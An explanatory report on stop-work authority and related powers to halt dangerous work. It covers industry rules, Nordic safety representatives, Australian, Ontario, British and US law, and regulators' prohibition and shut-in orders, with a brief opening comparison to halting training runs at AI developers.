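# Stop-work authority in oil, gas, chemicals and construction, and the right to halt work at AI developers

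## What stop-work authority is and how work gets stopped

Stop-work authority (SWA) is the right of any person on a site to halt work they believe is dangerous, without reprisal. It is common in oil and gas, chemicals and construction, where many employers make it a duty as well as a right. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the trade body for US oil and gas companies, gives it to all workers. Under the rules in API's *Stop Work Authority*, anyone who is discouraged from using it or penalized for doing so should report this to management immediately. A scaffolder may halt a crane lift, and an apprentice may halt a foreman's work. Companies that train the most capable AI models now face a similar question about who may halt a training run or a release that looks dangerous, and who may start it again.

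In most US workplaces, stop-work authority goes beyond what the law requires or protects. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, encourages stop-work programmes but does not require them, according to SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals. A worker who refuses a dangerous task has legal protection against retaliation. According to Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*, a worker who stops somebody else's task does not have the same protection, and so relies largely on the employer's promise not to retaliate. Offshore oil and gas is an exception, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* rules require operators to give all personnel stop-work authority. Another exception is SLAC, a national laboratory in California that runs particle accelerators. Its *Stop Work Procedure*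 (2025) is based on a Department of Energy safety rule that covers both refusing and stopping work.

The threshold for stopping work also varies. API's rules cover any conditions or behaviour that a worker considers unsafe. The offshore rule applies to imminent danger, which roughly means a condition that a reasonable person would expect to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. At SLAC, a less serious concern leads to a "pause", and the supervisor can usually resolve the concern without the full stop-work procedure.

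### Other ways work comes to a halt

Five other kinds of stop exist alongside SWA.

| Kind of stop | Who acts | Trigger | Whom it binds | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-work authority | Anyone on the site | Work they believe is dangerous | Everyone doing that work | Whoever the employer or the rule names |
| Refusal of a task | One worker | Reasonable belief in a danger of death or serious injury | That worker only | The worker, once the employer has corrected the hazard |
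| Safety representative's order | A worker chosen by colleagues or their union | Immediate danger to life or health | The employer and everyone on the halted work | The labour inspectorate or, in Sweden, employer and representative by agreement |
| Decision by the person in charge | The site's manager | The manager's own judgement | Everyone under the manager's command | The same manager |
| Regulator's order | An inspector or agency | In Britain, a risk of serious personal injury | The person or company that receives it | The recipient, after putting the danger right |
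| Automatic trip | Instruments | A reading beyond a set point | The equipment | Staff, who reset it |

When a worker refuses a dangerous task, only that worker stops, and everyone else may carry on. Under OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, the worker must first have asked the employer, where possible, to remove the danger, and the employer must have failed to do so. The worker must genuinely believe that the danger is imminent, a reasonable person must agree that it could kill or seriously injure, and there must be too little time to call in an inspector. OSHA advises the worker to stay on site until the employer orders them to leave, and allows 30 days to file a complaint about retaliation. Stop-work authority, by contrast, is meant to stop the job for everyone. Eric Bertolet, safety manager for a group of Louisiana contractors, told Safety+Health that an employer cannot simply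 give a stopped job to a more willing worker and has to find out what was wrong with it.

The law in the Nordic countries lets safety representatives stop other people's work. In Sweden, the danger must be both serious and immediate. If the employer agrees about the danger, work resumes when the representative accepts that the risk has gone. If not, the employer calls the inspectorate, which normally visits the same or the following day and either prohibits the work or lets it restart, according to the Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives*. In Norway, the inspectorate always decides when work can restart, according to the Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority's *Section 6-3. The safety representative's right to halt dangerous work*. Under the same section, representatives may halt work only as far as they consider necessary to avert the danger,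 and they are not liable for the employer's losses from the halt.

The person in charge of a site already has the right to stop work as part of commanding it. On an offshore platform or rig, this person is often called the offshore installation manager (OIM). US offshore operators must also identify who holds ultimate work authority (UWA), the power to make final decisions about activities on the facility. Anyone aboard a US facility may stop a dangerous job, but only the UWA holder may restart it.

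Regulators can stop work from outside the company. An inspector from Britain's Health and Safety Executive can serve a prohibition notice on whoever controls a dangerous activity. Under HSE's *Types of notice*, the inspector must see a risk of serious personal injury but need not find a breach of the law, and an appeal does not automatically suspend the notice. The US offshore regulator can order an operator to shut in a facility, closing off the flow from its wells. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General* provisions allow such an order for a threat of serious, irreparable or immediate harm, or for a violation of the law.

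An automatic trip takes the decision away from people. When instruments detect that a pressure or temperature has passed its set point, the system brings the equipment to a safe state. An interlock blocks a dangerous action before an operator or a control system can take it, and releases by itself. HSE says a trip should not reset itself unless the designers can justify it, so somebody has to look at the plant before it runs again. Engineers like trips because operators are less dependable. According to HSE's guidance, engineers typically assume that even in a well-designed system, an operator who has to take a safety action will fail to take the right one on one occasion in ten, or one in a hundred at best. A worker who must first decide whether to challenge a supervisor is unlikely to be more reliable.

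### From stop to restart

Company procedures tend to follow the same five steps: stop, notify, investigate, correct and resume. In *Sounding off to stop the hurt*, Routh (2016) describes a case from West Texas that shows most of them. Anthony Gonzales was a superintendent with the contractor Ref-Chem. His crew of six was about to weld a piece of metal inside the Navitas plant when they smelled gas.

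Work should stop quickly, with any argument about it left until afterwards. At SLAC, whoever sees the danger warns the people at risk and asks for the work to stop in a way that adds no new hazard. The person doing the work must then stop safely, even if the hazard is only perceived. In SHRM, Bertolet advises mentioning stop-work authority explicitly and sounding helpful rather than combative. Gonzales's crew stopped work simply by not starting to weld.

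Next, the people at the scene tell those responsible for the area. A subcontractor's worker at SLAC tells their own company's representative, who tells the laboratory's construction manager. If the danger is imminent, the report also goes up to the laboratory's director and the Department of Energy. Meanwhile, the area manager makes the equipment safe and uses labels, barricades or locks to warn anyone who has not heard that work has stopped.

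The investigation may be short. In Texas, gas monitors from both companies confirmed a leak three to four feet from where the crew meant to weld. If the monitors had shown nothing and everyone had agreed that the job was safe, the matter would have ended there. In that case, Bertolet thinks the crew should thank the person who spoke up. If people still disagree about the hazard, Occupational Health & Safety's *Stop Work Authority* (2019) recommends adding the proper experts to the group.

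At Navitas, the disagreement was over whether the hazard had been corrected. The plant's staff laid a wet blanket over the leak and declared the spot safe. Gonzales answered, "No, it's not good enough for me," and kept the crew off the job. The federal rules for offshore welding don't apply to a plant in Texas, but they suggest what better evidence of safety would look like. Outside a designated welding area, nobody may begin welding until the person in charge has advised in writing that it is safe and has inspected the area and the space below it. A fire watch with no other duties must stand by during the work and for 30 minutes afterwards, with a portable gas detector if the area has no detector of its own.

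At SLAC, several people share the decision to accept such evidence and restart work after an imminent-danger stop. Three officials must concur with the new controls, an associate laboratory director authorises the restart, and the area manager releases the work. Offshore, the decision belongs to the one person who holds ultimate work authority (UWA), who must ensure that it is recorded in writing. Under neither arrangement can the worker who called the stop veto the restart. At SLAC that worker can appeal, but the appeal goes to two of the officials who had to sign off on the restart.

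Routh, who directed OSHA's office in Lubbock, told the story because Gonzales had won a $1,000 prize from a regional safety network, so the case was chosen because it went well. Gonzales was also the crew's superintendent, and a newly hired welder might have found it harder to turn down the wet blanket.

### Operators and contractors

The two sides in that dispute worked for different companies, which is normal in these industries. The operator holds the lease or runs the plant and directs the work. US offshore law defines the operator as the person the leaseholders designate to control or manage operations. Contractors supply equipment and much of the crew, and may have contractors of their own.

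A contractor's employee who stops work is therefore interrupting a customer's business on the customer's premises. The contractor's staff may know their own task best, but the operator's staff know what is in the pipes. US offshore rules try to define the relationship in advance. The operator must check a contractor's safety record before hiring it, tell it of known hazards, and agree with it in writing on safety policies before work begins. The contractor must have its own written safe work practices. But the operator keeps overall responsibility and must verify that contractors' staff have the skills for the job and follow the operator's safety system.

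### Process safety and personal safety

Gas beside a weld is a fairly easy hazard to act on, because the crew can smell it and would be the first to get burned. Workers get no such warning of many of the worst hazards in a refinery or on a rig. Engineers distinguish between personal safety, which concerns falls, cuts and blows from moving objects, and process safety, which concerns preventing fires, explosions and releases from the industrial process itself. According to the Journal of Petroleum Technology, a process failure typically begins with a loss of containment, in which oil or gas escapes from the equipment meant to hold it.

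In *Process vs Personal Safety*, the chemical engineer Phil Eames describes several differences between personal and process accidents that matter when relying on workers to stop work. People can see an unguarded edge and imagine the fall, but the chain of events after a loss of process control is hard to picture and its scale is easy to underestimate. The person whose mistake causes a personal accident is often the one hurt, while the people whose actions lead to a process accident are rarely its victims, since they may be in a distant control room or may have done a poor repair long before. Telling people to "be safe" therefore has little effect when they face no immediate danger.

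Process accidents are also too rare for a site to learn much from counting them, and counting injuries does not solve this problem. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-sponsored body, warned in a bulletin that good personal safety does not ensure good process safety, and that injury rates may be a poor guide to it (CCPS, 2008). A plant can go a long time without losing a working day to injury while its protective equipment decays.

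Eames concludes that process safety should rest more on engineered design than on human intervention. That is a fair objection to relying heavily on stop-work authority, and Bertolet, who promotes the authority, partly agrees. He told Safety+Health that it can become "an inappropriate shift of responsibility" from employer to worker. Stop-work authority can still help against process hazards, but workers need written operating limits and the training to recognise when the plant is outside them, so that a reading on a screen can alert a control-room operator to danger as the smell of gas alerted Gonzales.

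### Why the stop must be orderly

Unlike putting off a weld, stopping a running chemical unit can add danger, because the unit holds hot or pressurised material that keeps reacting after the order to stop. Some processes reach a safe state only if emergency cooling keeps running or if the protective system injects an inhibitor, a chemical that slows or stops the reaction. Cutting all power at once could disable these protections.

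A shutdown is a planned series of steps from normal operation to rest, and a startup is the reverse. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) considers both significantly more hazardous than normal operation because they involve many non-routine procedures. It cites an estimate that process safety incidents happen five times more often during startup than during normal operation, and a 2010 study of refineries in which half of all such incidents occurred during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The first figure comes from a 1992 survey of large property losses, and the second does not separate shutdowns from the other events, so neither measures the risk of a single stop. EPA's *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) also describes startup as a particularly vulnerable time. Anyone who halts a unit therefore commits the plant to two risky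 operations, and a supervisor who hesitates may be concerned about safety as well as lost production.

A unit can still be dangerous after it is stopped. The CSB investigated a distillation column in Mississippi that exploded five weeks after it was shut down. Steam had leaked through valves and kept heating the chemical left inside. The CSB advises companies to keep monitoring pressure and temperature in idle equipment, and to isolate it with more than a single valve, which may leak.

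If an immediate halt would create further risks, such as the uncontrolled shutdown of a chemical process, HSE's *Notice* procedure directs inspectors to consider a deferred prohibition notice, which takes effect after a set period. HSE permits the delay only if stopping at once would be more dangerous than waiting. Under the US offshore rule, whoever receives a call to stop must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the work must make sure that it stops in an orderly and safe manner, so a worker can call a stop without knowing how to shut the equipment down.

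A crew that stops work on a well may still have to watch or secure it. For a producing well with its valves on the platform, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency action and safety system shutdown* section describes shutting in as closing two safety valves, one at the surface and one down the well. A well that is still being drilled needs more care because fluid from the rock may enter it at any time. Anyone can call a stop to the drilling, but under the Code's *Well Operations and Equipment* rules, somebody must keep continuous watch on the rig floor until the well is complete or abandoned, unless the crew has secured it with plugs, packers or a blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves that can seal the well. An operator that interrupts operations must notify the regulator's district manager. Before the rig moves off, the operator must also install two independent barriers, at least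 one of them mechanical, although the district manager may approve another method if a storm or other emergency leaves too little time.

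## Laws from the 1970s on that let workers and their safety representatives halt dangerous work

Sweden gave safety representatives the right to halt dangerous work in 1974. The law had let workers choose representatives since 1912, but they began as little more than contacts for the state's inspectors, according to Berg, Bergsten and colleagues in *Dags att tänka nytt*, a report for the main employers' organisation, the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise. *Skyddsombudets rättigheter*, a legal guide from LO, the confederation of blue-collar unions, says representatives often struggled because the law gave them too little backing. The Lund University sociologist Kjellberg (2019) places the reform in a period when the unions were growing more radical, miners had gone on strike and rationalisation was making work more stressful.

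Norway followed with its Working Environment Act of 1977. In both countries, a stop keeps people away from the danger until a state inspector can judge it. Lawmakers elsewhere were more cautious. Britain gave safety representatives no power to stop work, Ontario required someone from the employer's side to agree to a stop, and the United States protected only workers who refuse a task.

### The Swedish representative's stop

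Any Swedish workplace with five or more regular employees must have a safety representative. A local union with a collective agreement appoints the representative, or the employees do if there is no such union. Under chapter 6, section 7 of *The Swedish Work Environment Act*, the representative may halt work that involves immediate and serious danger to an employee's life or health if going to the employer does not bring an immediate remedy. The threshold is lower for someone who works alone, whose work the representative may halt if safety calls for it. A representative may also halt work that violates an inspector's prohibition. Since 2010 the right has covered hired-in workers as well as the employer's own staff.

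The representative tells the employer that the work has stopped and why. The Swedish Work Environment Authority accepts a spoken order, but the representative must then write down the reasons and keep the note. The stop ends when the representative and employer agree or, if they can't, when the Authority decides, sometimes by telephone. Both sides then have three weeks to appeal to the administrative court.

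Workers left idle by a stop keep their full pay if the representative had good grounds for it. LO takes this rule from two Labour Court judgments of 1979, and accepts that workers could face legal consequences if the grounds were poor. Representatives are better protected, because the Act frees them from liability for any loss that a stop causes. LO also cites a 2001 judgment that they are not liable for failing to stop a job they should have stopped. At worst, representatives can lose their post, and only those who appointed them can remove them. But an unjustified stop can cost their colleagues wages, which gives representatives some reason to be careful.

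Employers may not obstruct safety representatives or give them worse pay or conditions because of their role. An employer who does so owes damages, and the court must take non-financial harm into account. Steinberg, a labour law scholar who has researched safety representatives, writes in *Förödande lagtolkning av Arbetsmiljöverket* that workers who are not representatives may stop their own work if they face serious danger, after turning to the employer or the representative if there is time.

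### The Norwegian halt

Section 6-3 of Norway's Act similarly lets a safety representative halt work if they consider that employees' life or health is in immediate danger and that the danger cannot be averted any other way. *Safety Representative*, a guide from Norway's Labour Inspection Authority (Arbeidstilsynet), gives the examples of people working on a roof without fall protection or using a saw without a guard.

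The illness or injury itself may take years to appear. A representative who suspects asbestos in a building can halt its demolition until the employer has measured it, because even a short exposure may cause harm. If only long exposure would make people ill, the representative cannot halt the work, since there is time to deal with the problem otherwise. The guide also allows a halt where the employer has done too little about threats and violence, which may cause delayed injuries.

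The representative must tell the employer without delay that work has been halted and why, and then help find a solution. Section 6-3 mentions only the inspectorate as the body that ends a halt. In practice, Arbeidstilsynet lets the employer and the representative restart the work themselves if they agree on a solution. Once either of them calls in the inspectorate, everyone must wait for its decision. Larger workplaces also have a senior safety representative, who coordinates the others and can halt work independently but cannot overrule a colleague's halt.

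Norwegian representatives are protected from liability even if they overestimate the risk and halt work unnecessarily. But they may have to pay damages if they halt it for another reason, such as to protest a management plan that endangers nobody. The Swedish provision has no such exception in its wording, and Swedish employers have asked for something similar.

### The charge of abuse and the Swedish figures

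In April 2009 the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise wrote to the government to propose changes to the Act. It argued that representatives should not be able to use their right to stop production as an alternative form of strike, and that those who abused the role should be personally accountable and liable to compensate the employer. Eurofound's *Conflict between social partners over proposed work environment changes* (2009) reports that the presidents of 15 unions replied in a newspaper article that reducing representatives' power would not improve anyone's working environment. The metalworkers' union, IF Metall, blamed most breaches of safety rules on a lack of knowledge and wanted training rather than compensation claims. Eurofound's account includes no estimate from either side of how many stops were improper.

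The Swedish Work Environment Authority (Arbetsmiljöverket) comes closest to providing a count of stops. Its annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025*, lists the stops that employers asked it to rule on.

| Year | Stops referred to the Authority | Inspections in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 103 (30 about the coronavirus) | 62 |
| 2022 | 103 (4 about the coronavirus) | 47 |
| 2023 | 90 | 39 |
| 2024 | 76 | 31 |
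| 2025 | 112 | 51 |

The figure for 2025 is the highest of the five years, and the previous year's is the lowest. The figures count only disputes. Nobody has to report a stop that the employer accepts, so the true number of stops in each year must be larger.

These figures do not show who was right. There are fewer inspections than cases because the Authority often persuades the two sides to settle the matter themselves, and it decides some other cases from documents and telephone calls. The annual report does not give the number of stops the Authority upheld. Their share would be hard to interpret anyway, because when an employer removes the danger before the inspector arrives, there is nothing left to prohibit.

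Most of the 112 cases in 2025 came from industries that people don't usually associate with stopping work. Health care and social services accounted for 36, education for 19, transport and storage for 12, and public administration and defence for 8. Construction and manufacturing are not listed separately and fall within the remaining 37. The most common reasons were threats and violence, followed by the indoor environment.

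The 112 disputed stops in a year are few for a supposed substitute for strikes. The white-collar unions in one confederation, TCO, had 24,787 safety representatives, according to Arbetsmiljöverket (2024). In 2025 employers reported 24,479 deaths, serious injuries and serious near misses at work. Representatives can also ask the Authority to order improvements without stopping anything, a slower procedure that they used 469 times that year.

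However, the figures cannot show representatives' motives. A representative might win a concession by threatening a stop that never takes place, and the figures would not include it. The employers' objection may well be fair in particular disputes, but the evidence here gives little support for it as a description of how representatives generally behave. By 2017 the confederation seemed to have other priorities. The three main demands in the report by Berg and colleagues concerned who appoints representatives, which workplaces need them, and the regional representatives who visit small firms. The report also called for research into the effects of different ways of organising safety work, so the employers evidently found the existing evidence inadequate too.

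A dispute at a bus depot near Stockholm shows how hard it can be to tell a proper stop from an improper one. Most of the details come from the union's pleadings in a later lawsuit, as recorded in the Labour Court's judgment (Arbetsdomstolen, *Dom nr 29/15*, 2015). In January 2013 the depot's principal safety representative ordered a traffic supervisor to have no further contact with drivers, some of whom felt the supervisor mistreated them. The bus company, Arriva, promised training and a meeting, and the representative suspended the stop the same day. He reimposed it six days later because the supervisor would not take part. The Authority lifted it the following day.

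Drivers and managers at the depot had been at odds over new work schedules for months, so an employer could cite this as a stop that grew out of an industrial dispute. Arriva accused the representative of mistreating supervisors, listed about 50 incidents and asked the union to remove him, but the union refused. Three weeks after lifting the stop, the Authority told Arriva that the company had not made its rules against degrading treatment clear enough. A year later it ordered improvements, under threat of a fine of 250,000 kronor. On this account the representative had found a real problem but probably chosen the wrong remedy, and a table of upheld and rejected stops would show only that his stop was rejected.

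### Checks on the power in Australia and Ontario

Australia and Ontario have addressed the risk of misuse by attaching conditions to the power. Under section 85 of Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2011, a model law that every state except Victoria has adopted, a health and safety representative may direct workers in their own group to stop work. The representative must have a reasonable concern that the work would expose the workers to a serious risk from an immediate or imminent hazard. The representative must normally consult the business first, and may give the direction only if those talks fail to resolve the matter. If the risk is too serious and immediate to allow this, the representative may give the direction first and consult as soon as practicable afterwards.

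Only representatives who have completed the prescribed training may give such a direction. They must tell the business about it, and the workers must stay available for suitable alternative work. Either side can ask the regulator to send an inspector. Representatives are not personally liable for what they do in good faith, but a court or tribunal, depending on the state, can disqualify one who uses the power for an improper purpose. This is close to what the Swedish employers wanted, except that the penalty is losing the role rather than paying for lost production.

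Ontario went further in 1990, when it amended its Occupational Health and Safety Act to allow joint stoppages. Many workplaces there have a joint health and safety committee on which at least one member from each side, workers and management, has passed a certification course. A certified member who believes that there are "dangerous circumstances" first asks a supervisor to investigate. If still not satisfied, the member brings in a certified member from the other side. If the two agree, they can direct the employer to stop the work, and the employer must comply at once. If they disagree, either may call an inspector. The two members can cancel a stop-work direction together once the employer has acted, and an inspector can also cancel it.

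The definition of dangerous circumstances is also narrow. It requires that someone is breaking the Act or its regulations, that the breach endangers a worker, and that any delay in controlling the danger could seriously endanger someone. A new hazard that no regulation covers may not qualify unless it breaches one of the Act's general duties.

A joint stoppage is hard to misuse as a strike because a manager has to agree to it. It is also likely to be slow, because the worker has to find a supervisor and then a second certified member, perhaps in the middle of a night shift, and that second member answers to the company that will bear the cost. If the labour relations board finds that joint stoppages will not protect the workers at a particular workplace, the Act allows it to let a certified member stop work alone. An employer can also volunteer for that arrangement. Anyone who believes that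 a certified member has used the power recklessly or in bad faith can complain to the board, which may cancel the member's certification. The board can also hear a complaint that a member recklessly failed to use the power, whereas Swedish representatives face no legal penalty for inaction.

Ontario workers can still individually refuse a dangerous task, except for police officers, firefighters and some others whose jobs involve danger or on whom other people's lives depend.

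### Britain's representatives without the power

Britain introduced union safety representatives through regulations made in 1977. They may investigate hazards, inspect the workplace and take up complaints, and the employer must give them paid time to do so. They cannot order work to stop, so a representative who wants a job halted has to persuade the employer or call an inspector, who can serve a prohibition notice. After the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, the government made separate regulations for offshore representatives, but these representatives cannot halt work by themselves either.

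British law protects the individual instead. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employer may not dismiss or penalise employees for leaving their workplace, or refusing to return, because of a danger that they reasonably believe is serious and imminent and that they cannot reasonably be expected to avert. The belief need not be correct. A worker who leaves an unsafe trench is therefore fairly well protected.

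### The United States and *Whirlpool v. Marshall*

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gives workers the right to ask for an inspection and forbids employers to retaliate against those who exercise their rights under the Act, but it does not mention a right to refuse dangerous work. In 1973 the Secretary of Labor issued a regulation that interpreted the ban on retaliation as including a right to refuse such work, under strict conditions that OSHA still applies.

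The test case came from a Whirlpool appliance factory in Marion, Ohio. Overhead conveyors carried parts through the plant, and a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught anything that fell. Maintenance workers had to clear the screen and sometimes stepped onto it to do so. Several had fallen partly through, and the company had begun to install stronger mesh. On 28 June 1974, a worker fell to his death through a section of the old mesh.

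Whirlpool made some repairs and forbade maintenance staff to step on the screen or its supporting frame. Two maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, were still worried. They raised the matter with the maintenance superintendent and then with the plant's safety director, who gave them the phone number of the local OSHA office. Deemer called the office. On the next night shift, their foreman told them to work on a section of the old screen, and they refused. The company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

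The Secretary of Labor sued on their behalf. Whirlpool argued that the regulation was invalid because Congress had considered and rejected a similar right. Opponents of one early bill had attacked it as "strike with pay", an objection much like the one Swedish employers raised in 2009. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation. It reasoned that although Congress had been unwilling to make employers pay workers who walked away from a hazard, this did not mean employers could punish them. The Court also reasoned that an Act meant to prevent deaths could hardly require workers to choose between their jobs and a serious risk of being killed.

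The Court also described the limits of the right. The regulation does not require an employer to pay workers for the time they spend refusing a task, as long as the employer does not discriminate. Workers who refuse lose their protection if a court later finds that they acted unreasonably or in bad faith. They also have no power to make the employer correct the hazard, so the foreman could still ask someone else to go onto the old mesh after Deemer and Cornwell refused.

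The National Labor Relations Act also protects workers who refuse dangerous work together. It covers most private-sector employees but excludes supervisors. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court protected seven machinists who had walked out of a bitterly cold workshop, without considering whether their decision was reasonable. A union contract can remove much of this protection. In *Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers* (1974), the Court held that a duty to take disputes to arbitration could bar a strike over safety unless the union had objective evidence, not just an honest belief, that conditions were abnormally dangerous. Some American unions have since bargained for a stop-work right in their contracts.

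## Regulators' orders to stop work in construction and process plants

An OSHA inspector who finds people in imminent danger has to seek a court order to stop the work, so nobody at the local office could stop it when Virgil Deemer phoned about the screen at the Whirlpool plant. US mine inspectors can order everyone out of a mine at once, and British inspectors can forbid almost any dangerous work on the spot. These arrangements differ in how they balance acting quickly against avoiding a costly mistake.

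### The British prohibition notice

Section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 lets an inspector issue a prohibition notice if, in the inspector's opinion, an activity involves or will involve a risk of serious personal injury. Lady Black quotes the section in the UK Supreme Court's *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018). An inspector can therefore act before the risk arises, for example by banning an excavation before anyone starts to dig. The notice must state the inspector's opinion and specify what creates the risk.

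HSE can serve a prohibition notice even when the danger is not imminent. In July 2026 it served its first on an occupational health provider, a firm that checks other companies' workers for signs of work-related disease. The provider's staff were unqualified and unsupervised, so they might have missed early signs of serious illness, according to Gordons' *The HSE issues first ever Prohibition Notice* (2026). Such diseases can take years to develop, so a test of imminent danger might well have ruled out the notice.

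Inspectors may withdraw a deferred notice before it takes effect, but they cannot withdraw an immediate one, even if they conclude it was a mistake. Only an appeal can remove it. The recipient has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal, which can suspend the notice until it decides the case. The company can restart work without an inspector's approval, but it risks prosecution if it has not remedied what the notice specified.

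Breaching a notice is a crime, and it remains one even if a tribunal later cancels the notice. HSE's *News updates* (2025) reports a fine of £165,000 for a construction firm that ignored a prohibition notice after warnings about fire safety. A company that obeys a notice still loses working time, and it may also lose contracts, because HSE lists notices in a public database that customers can check. The inspector's side told the Supreme Court that companies very commonly appeal just to keep their notices out of the database.

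### When the danger turns out not to have been there

The Chevron case began in April 2013, when an inspector named Conner and three specialist colleagues visited a Chevron installation in the North Sea. People reached the installation mainly by helicopter, and the stairways and steel gratings leading to the helideck had corroded. One of the inspectors tested a panel by striking it with a fire axe. Conner concluded that people could fall through the metal and that the corrosion made evacuation unsafe, and served a prohibition notice.

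Chevron appealed in May and had the metalwork removed and tested in July. According to the expert's report of March 2014, every piece met the British Standard for strength except the panel that the inspector had hit with the axe, which might well have passed too if it had not been damaged.

The tribunal had to decide whether to judge the notice by what Conner could have known at the time or by what the tests later showed. It would have upheld the notice with some changes on Conner's information, but it cancelled the notice because the later evidence showed there had been no risk of serious injury. The Scottish appeal court agreed. But the Court of Appeal in England had taken the opposite view in a 2015 case, reasoning that inspectors act in possible emergencies and that a notice may be justified even if later events show there was no danger.

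In February 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with Chevron. Lady Black held that an appeal is against the notice, not the inspector's opinion. The tribunal must establish what the risk was when the inspector served the notice, and may use any relevant evidence. If there was no risk, the tribunal can cancel the notice without criticism of the inspector, who often has to decide quickly and with incomplete information. Lady Black also suggested that inspectors might feel less inhibited about serving notices if they know a tribunal can correct a mistake.

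That is a sensible way to treat someone who has to decide quickly. Conner acted reasonably in stopping people from using badly corroded stairs, whatever the laboratory found later. The company benefits less, because a tribunal may cancel, affirm or modify a notice, but section 24, which governs appeals, does not mention compensation for lost time. Chevron waited eleven months for the expert's report and almost five years for the final ruling, though much of the later delay concerned the point of law. A successful appeal therefore does more to clear a company's name than to save it money. Gunnyeon (2018) writes in *HSE appeals* that, before the ruling, notices had been hard to overturn even where a company could show that its practices were safe.

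It is cheaper for an employer to have the evidence ready beforehand. If Chevron had been able to show Conner recent strength tests, he might not have served the notice. Lady Black thought that the prospect of a notice gives employers a good reason to keep such evidence.

### American inspectors, with and without a court

Section 13 of the US Occupational Safety and Health Act, which appears in OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, leaves the decision to stop work to a federal district court. The Secretary of Labor must ask the court for an order, and the danger must be too pressing for OSHA's usual enforcement to remove it in time. The inspector must tell the workers and the employer about the danger and say that he or she is recommending court action. A temporary order made without notice to the employer lasts no more than five days.

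OSHA can still put pressure on an employer before going to court. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the agency sends an inspector immediately when it receives a complaint of imminent danger. If the employer does not correct the hazard, OSHA may post a notice of imminent danger at the workplace and also go to court. The notice does not stop the work, but if a worker refuses the task, it should help them show that their fear was reasonable.

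Workers can also sue if the Secretary arbitrarily fails to seek an order. In July 2020, three advocacy groups sued on behalf of workers at the Maid-Rite plant in Pennsylvania, who considered its Covid-19 precautions inadequate. The district court dismissed the case and the groups appealed, according to Fisher Phillips' *Workers Aim to Outmaneuver OSHA and Seek Court Relief*. A win would only have required the Secretary to ask for an order, which a judge could have refused.

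Mine inspectors do not need a judge's approval to stop work. Under section 107 of the Mine Act, in *Title 30* of the U.S. Code, an inspector who finds an imminent danger determines the affected area and orders the operator to withdraw everyone from it, with a few exceptions. Those withdrawn must stay out until an inspector determines that the danger has gone. Caruana reports in *MSHA announces results of July impact inspections* that two such orders in one series of inspections removed miners from unprotected walkways near open water.

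The operator has 30 days to contest the order before a review commission, but neither the commission nor the courts may suspend it while they consider the case. Mine operators have less protection against a mistaken order than British companies, which can ask a tribunal to suspend one. The miners' representative may also contest a decision to relax or end an order, so workers can formally challenge a restart they think is premature.

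Section 107 has a separate procedure for hazards that existing technology cannot correct. It applies when an inspector finds that conditions are not yet an imminent danger, but that there is no reasonable assurance that continued mining will not lead to one. The Secretary then investigates, offers a public hearing and may order people out. This is much slower than an imminent-danger order, but it puts the burden on the operator to show that continuing is safe enough.

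Offshore inspectors can choose how much of a facility to shut down. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) regulated US offshore oil and gas until the government merged it with a sister agency to form MMA (MMA, *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table*, 2026). According to BSEE's *Incidents of Noncompliance (INCs)*, an inspector who finds a violation can issue a warning, shut in one component or shut in the whole facility. Shutting in one component can take a faulty pump out of service while the rest of the platform keeps running. A shut-in lasts until the operator has corrected the violation, and the operator has 60 days to appeal.

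City building departments make a similar choice on construction sites. During a two-month sweep of 920 low-rise sites, New York City's inspectors issued 34 full stop-work orders and 75 partial ones, according to Claims Journal (2013). The number of orders issued by the city rose from 5,637 in 2011 to 8,326 in 2015 (up to 18 December), according to The Habitat Group (2016). The city issued another 4,580 in the first half of 2016, most often for missing guardrails and exposed holes, according to Building Design + Construction's *Stop-work orders in New York City up sharply this year* (2016). City officials called the orders vital to public safety, but critics complained that inspectors were too quick to shut down jobs and had no written guidelines for doing so.

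### How often inspectors stop work, and what it achieves

Recent counts are available from HSE, WorkSafe New Zealand's *WorkSafe strengthens frontline capability and practical support to make work safer* (2026) and, for the American part of the Gulf of Mexico, Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog that compiles BSEE's data. The British inspection figure, from HSE (2026), excludes planned inspections of major-hazard sites.

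| Regulator | Orders to stop | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, Great Britain | About 1,200 prohibition notices (2024/25) | 14,927 (2025/26) |
| WorkSafe New Zealand | 1,081 prohibition notices (2025/26) | 12,880 (2025/26) |
| BSEE, Gulf | 445 component and 84 facility shut-ins (2025) | 3,179 facility visits (2025) |

These totals are a poor measure of how dangerous workplaces are. HSE had issued about 1,800 prohibition notices the year before, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The total therefore fell by about a third in a year, and British workplaces are unlikely to have become that much safer in that time. Bridges reports in *HSE steps up scrutiny of workplace health risks* that HSE's notices of all kinds then rose from over 4,400 to over 4,800. New Zealand's inspectors issued almost as many prohibition notices as Britain's, though the country has less than a tenth of the population.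 The numbers probably depend more on where inspectors go and how readily they use the power than on how dangerous the work is.

A warning can also be more serious than a stop. Bud's Offshore Energy gives the example of a safety device slightly out of tolerance, which leads to a component shut-in even though the crew corrects it on the spot. A warning about structural decay may matter more. The totals also count orders rather than the hours or weeks of work lost.

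It is even harder to tell how often inspectors stop safe work. The US Mine Safety and Health Administration publishes a list of its imminent-danger orders since July 2010, but leaves out those that have been vacated, which are the most likely to have been mistakes.

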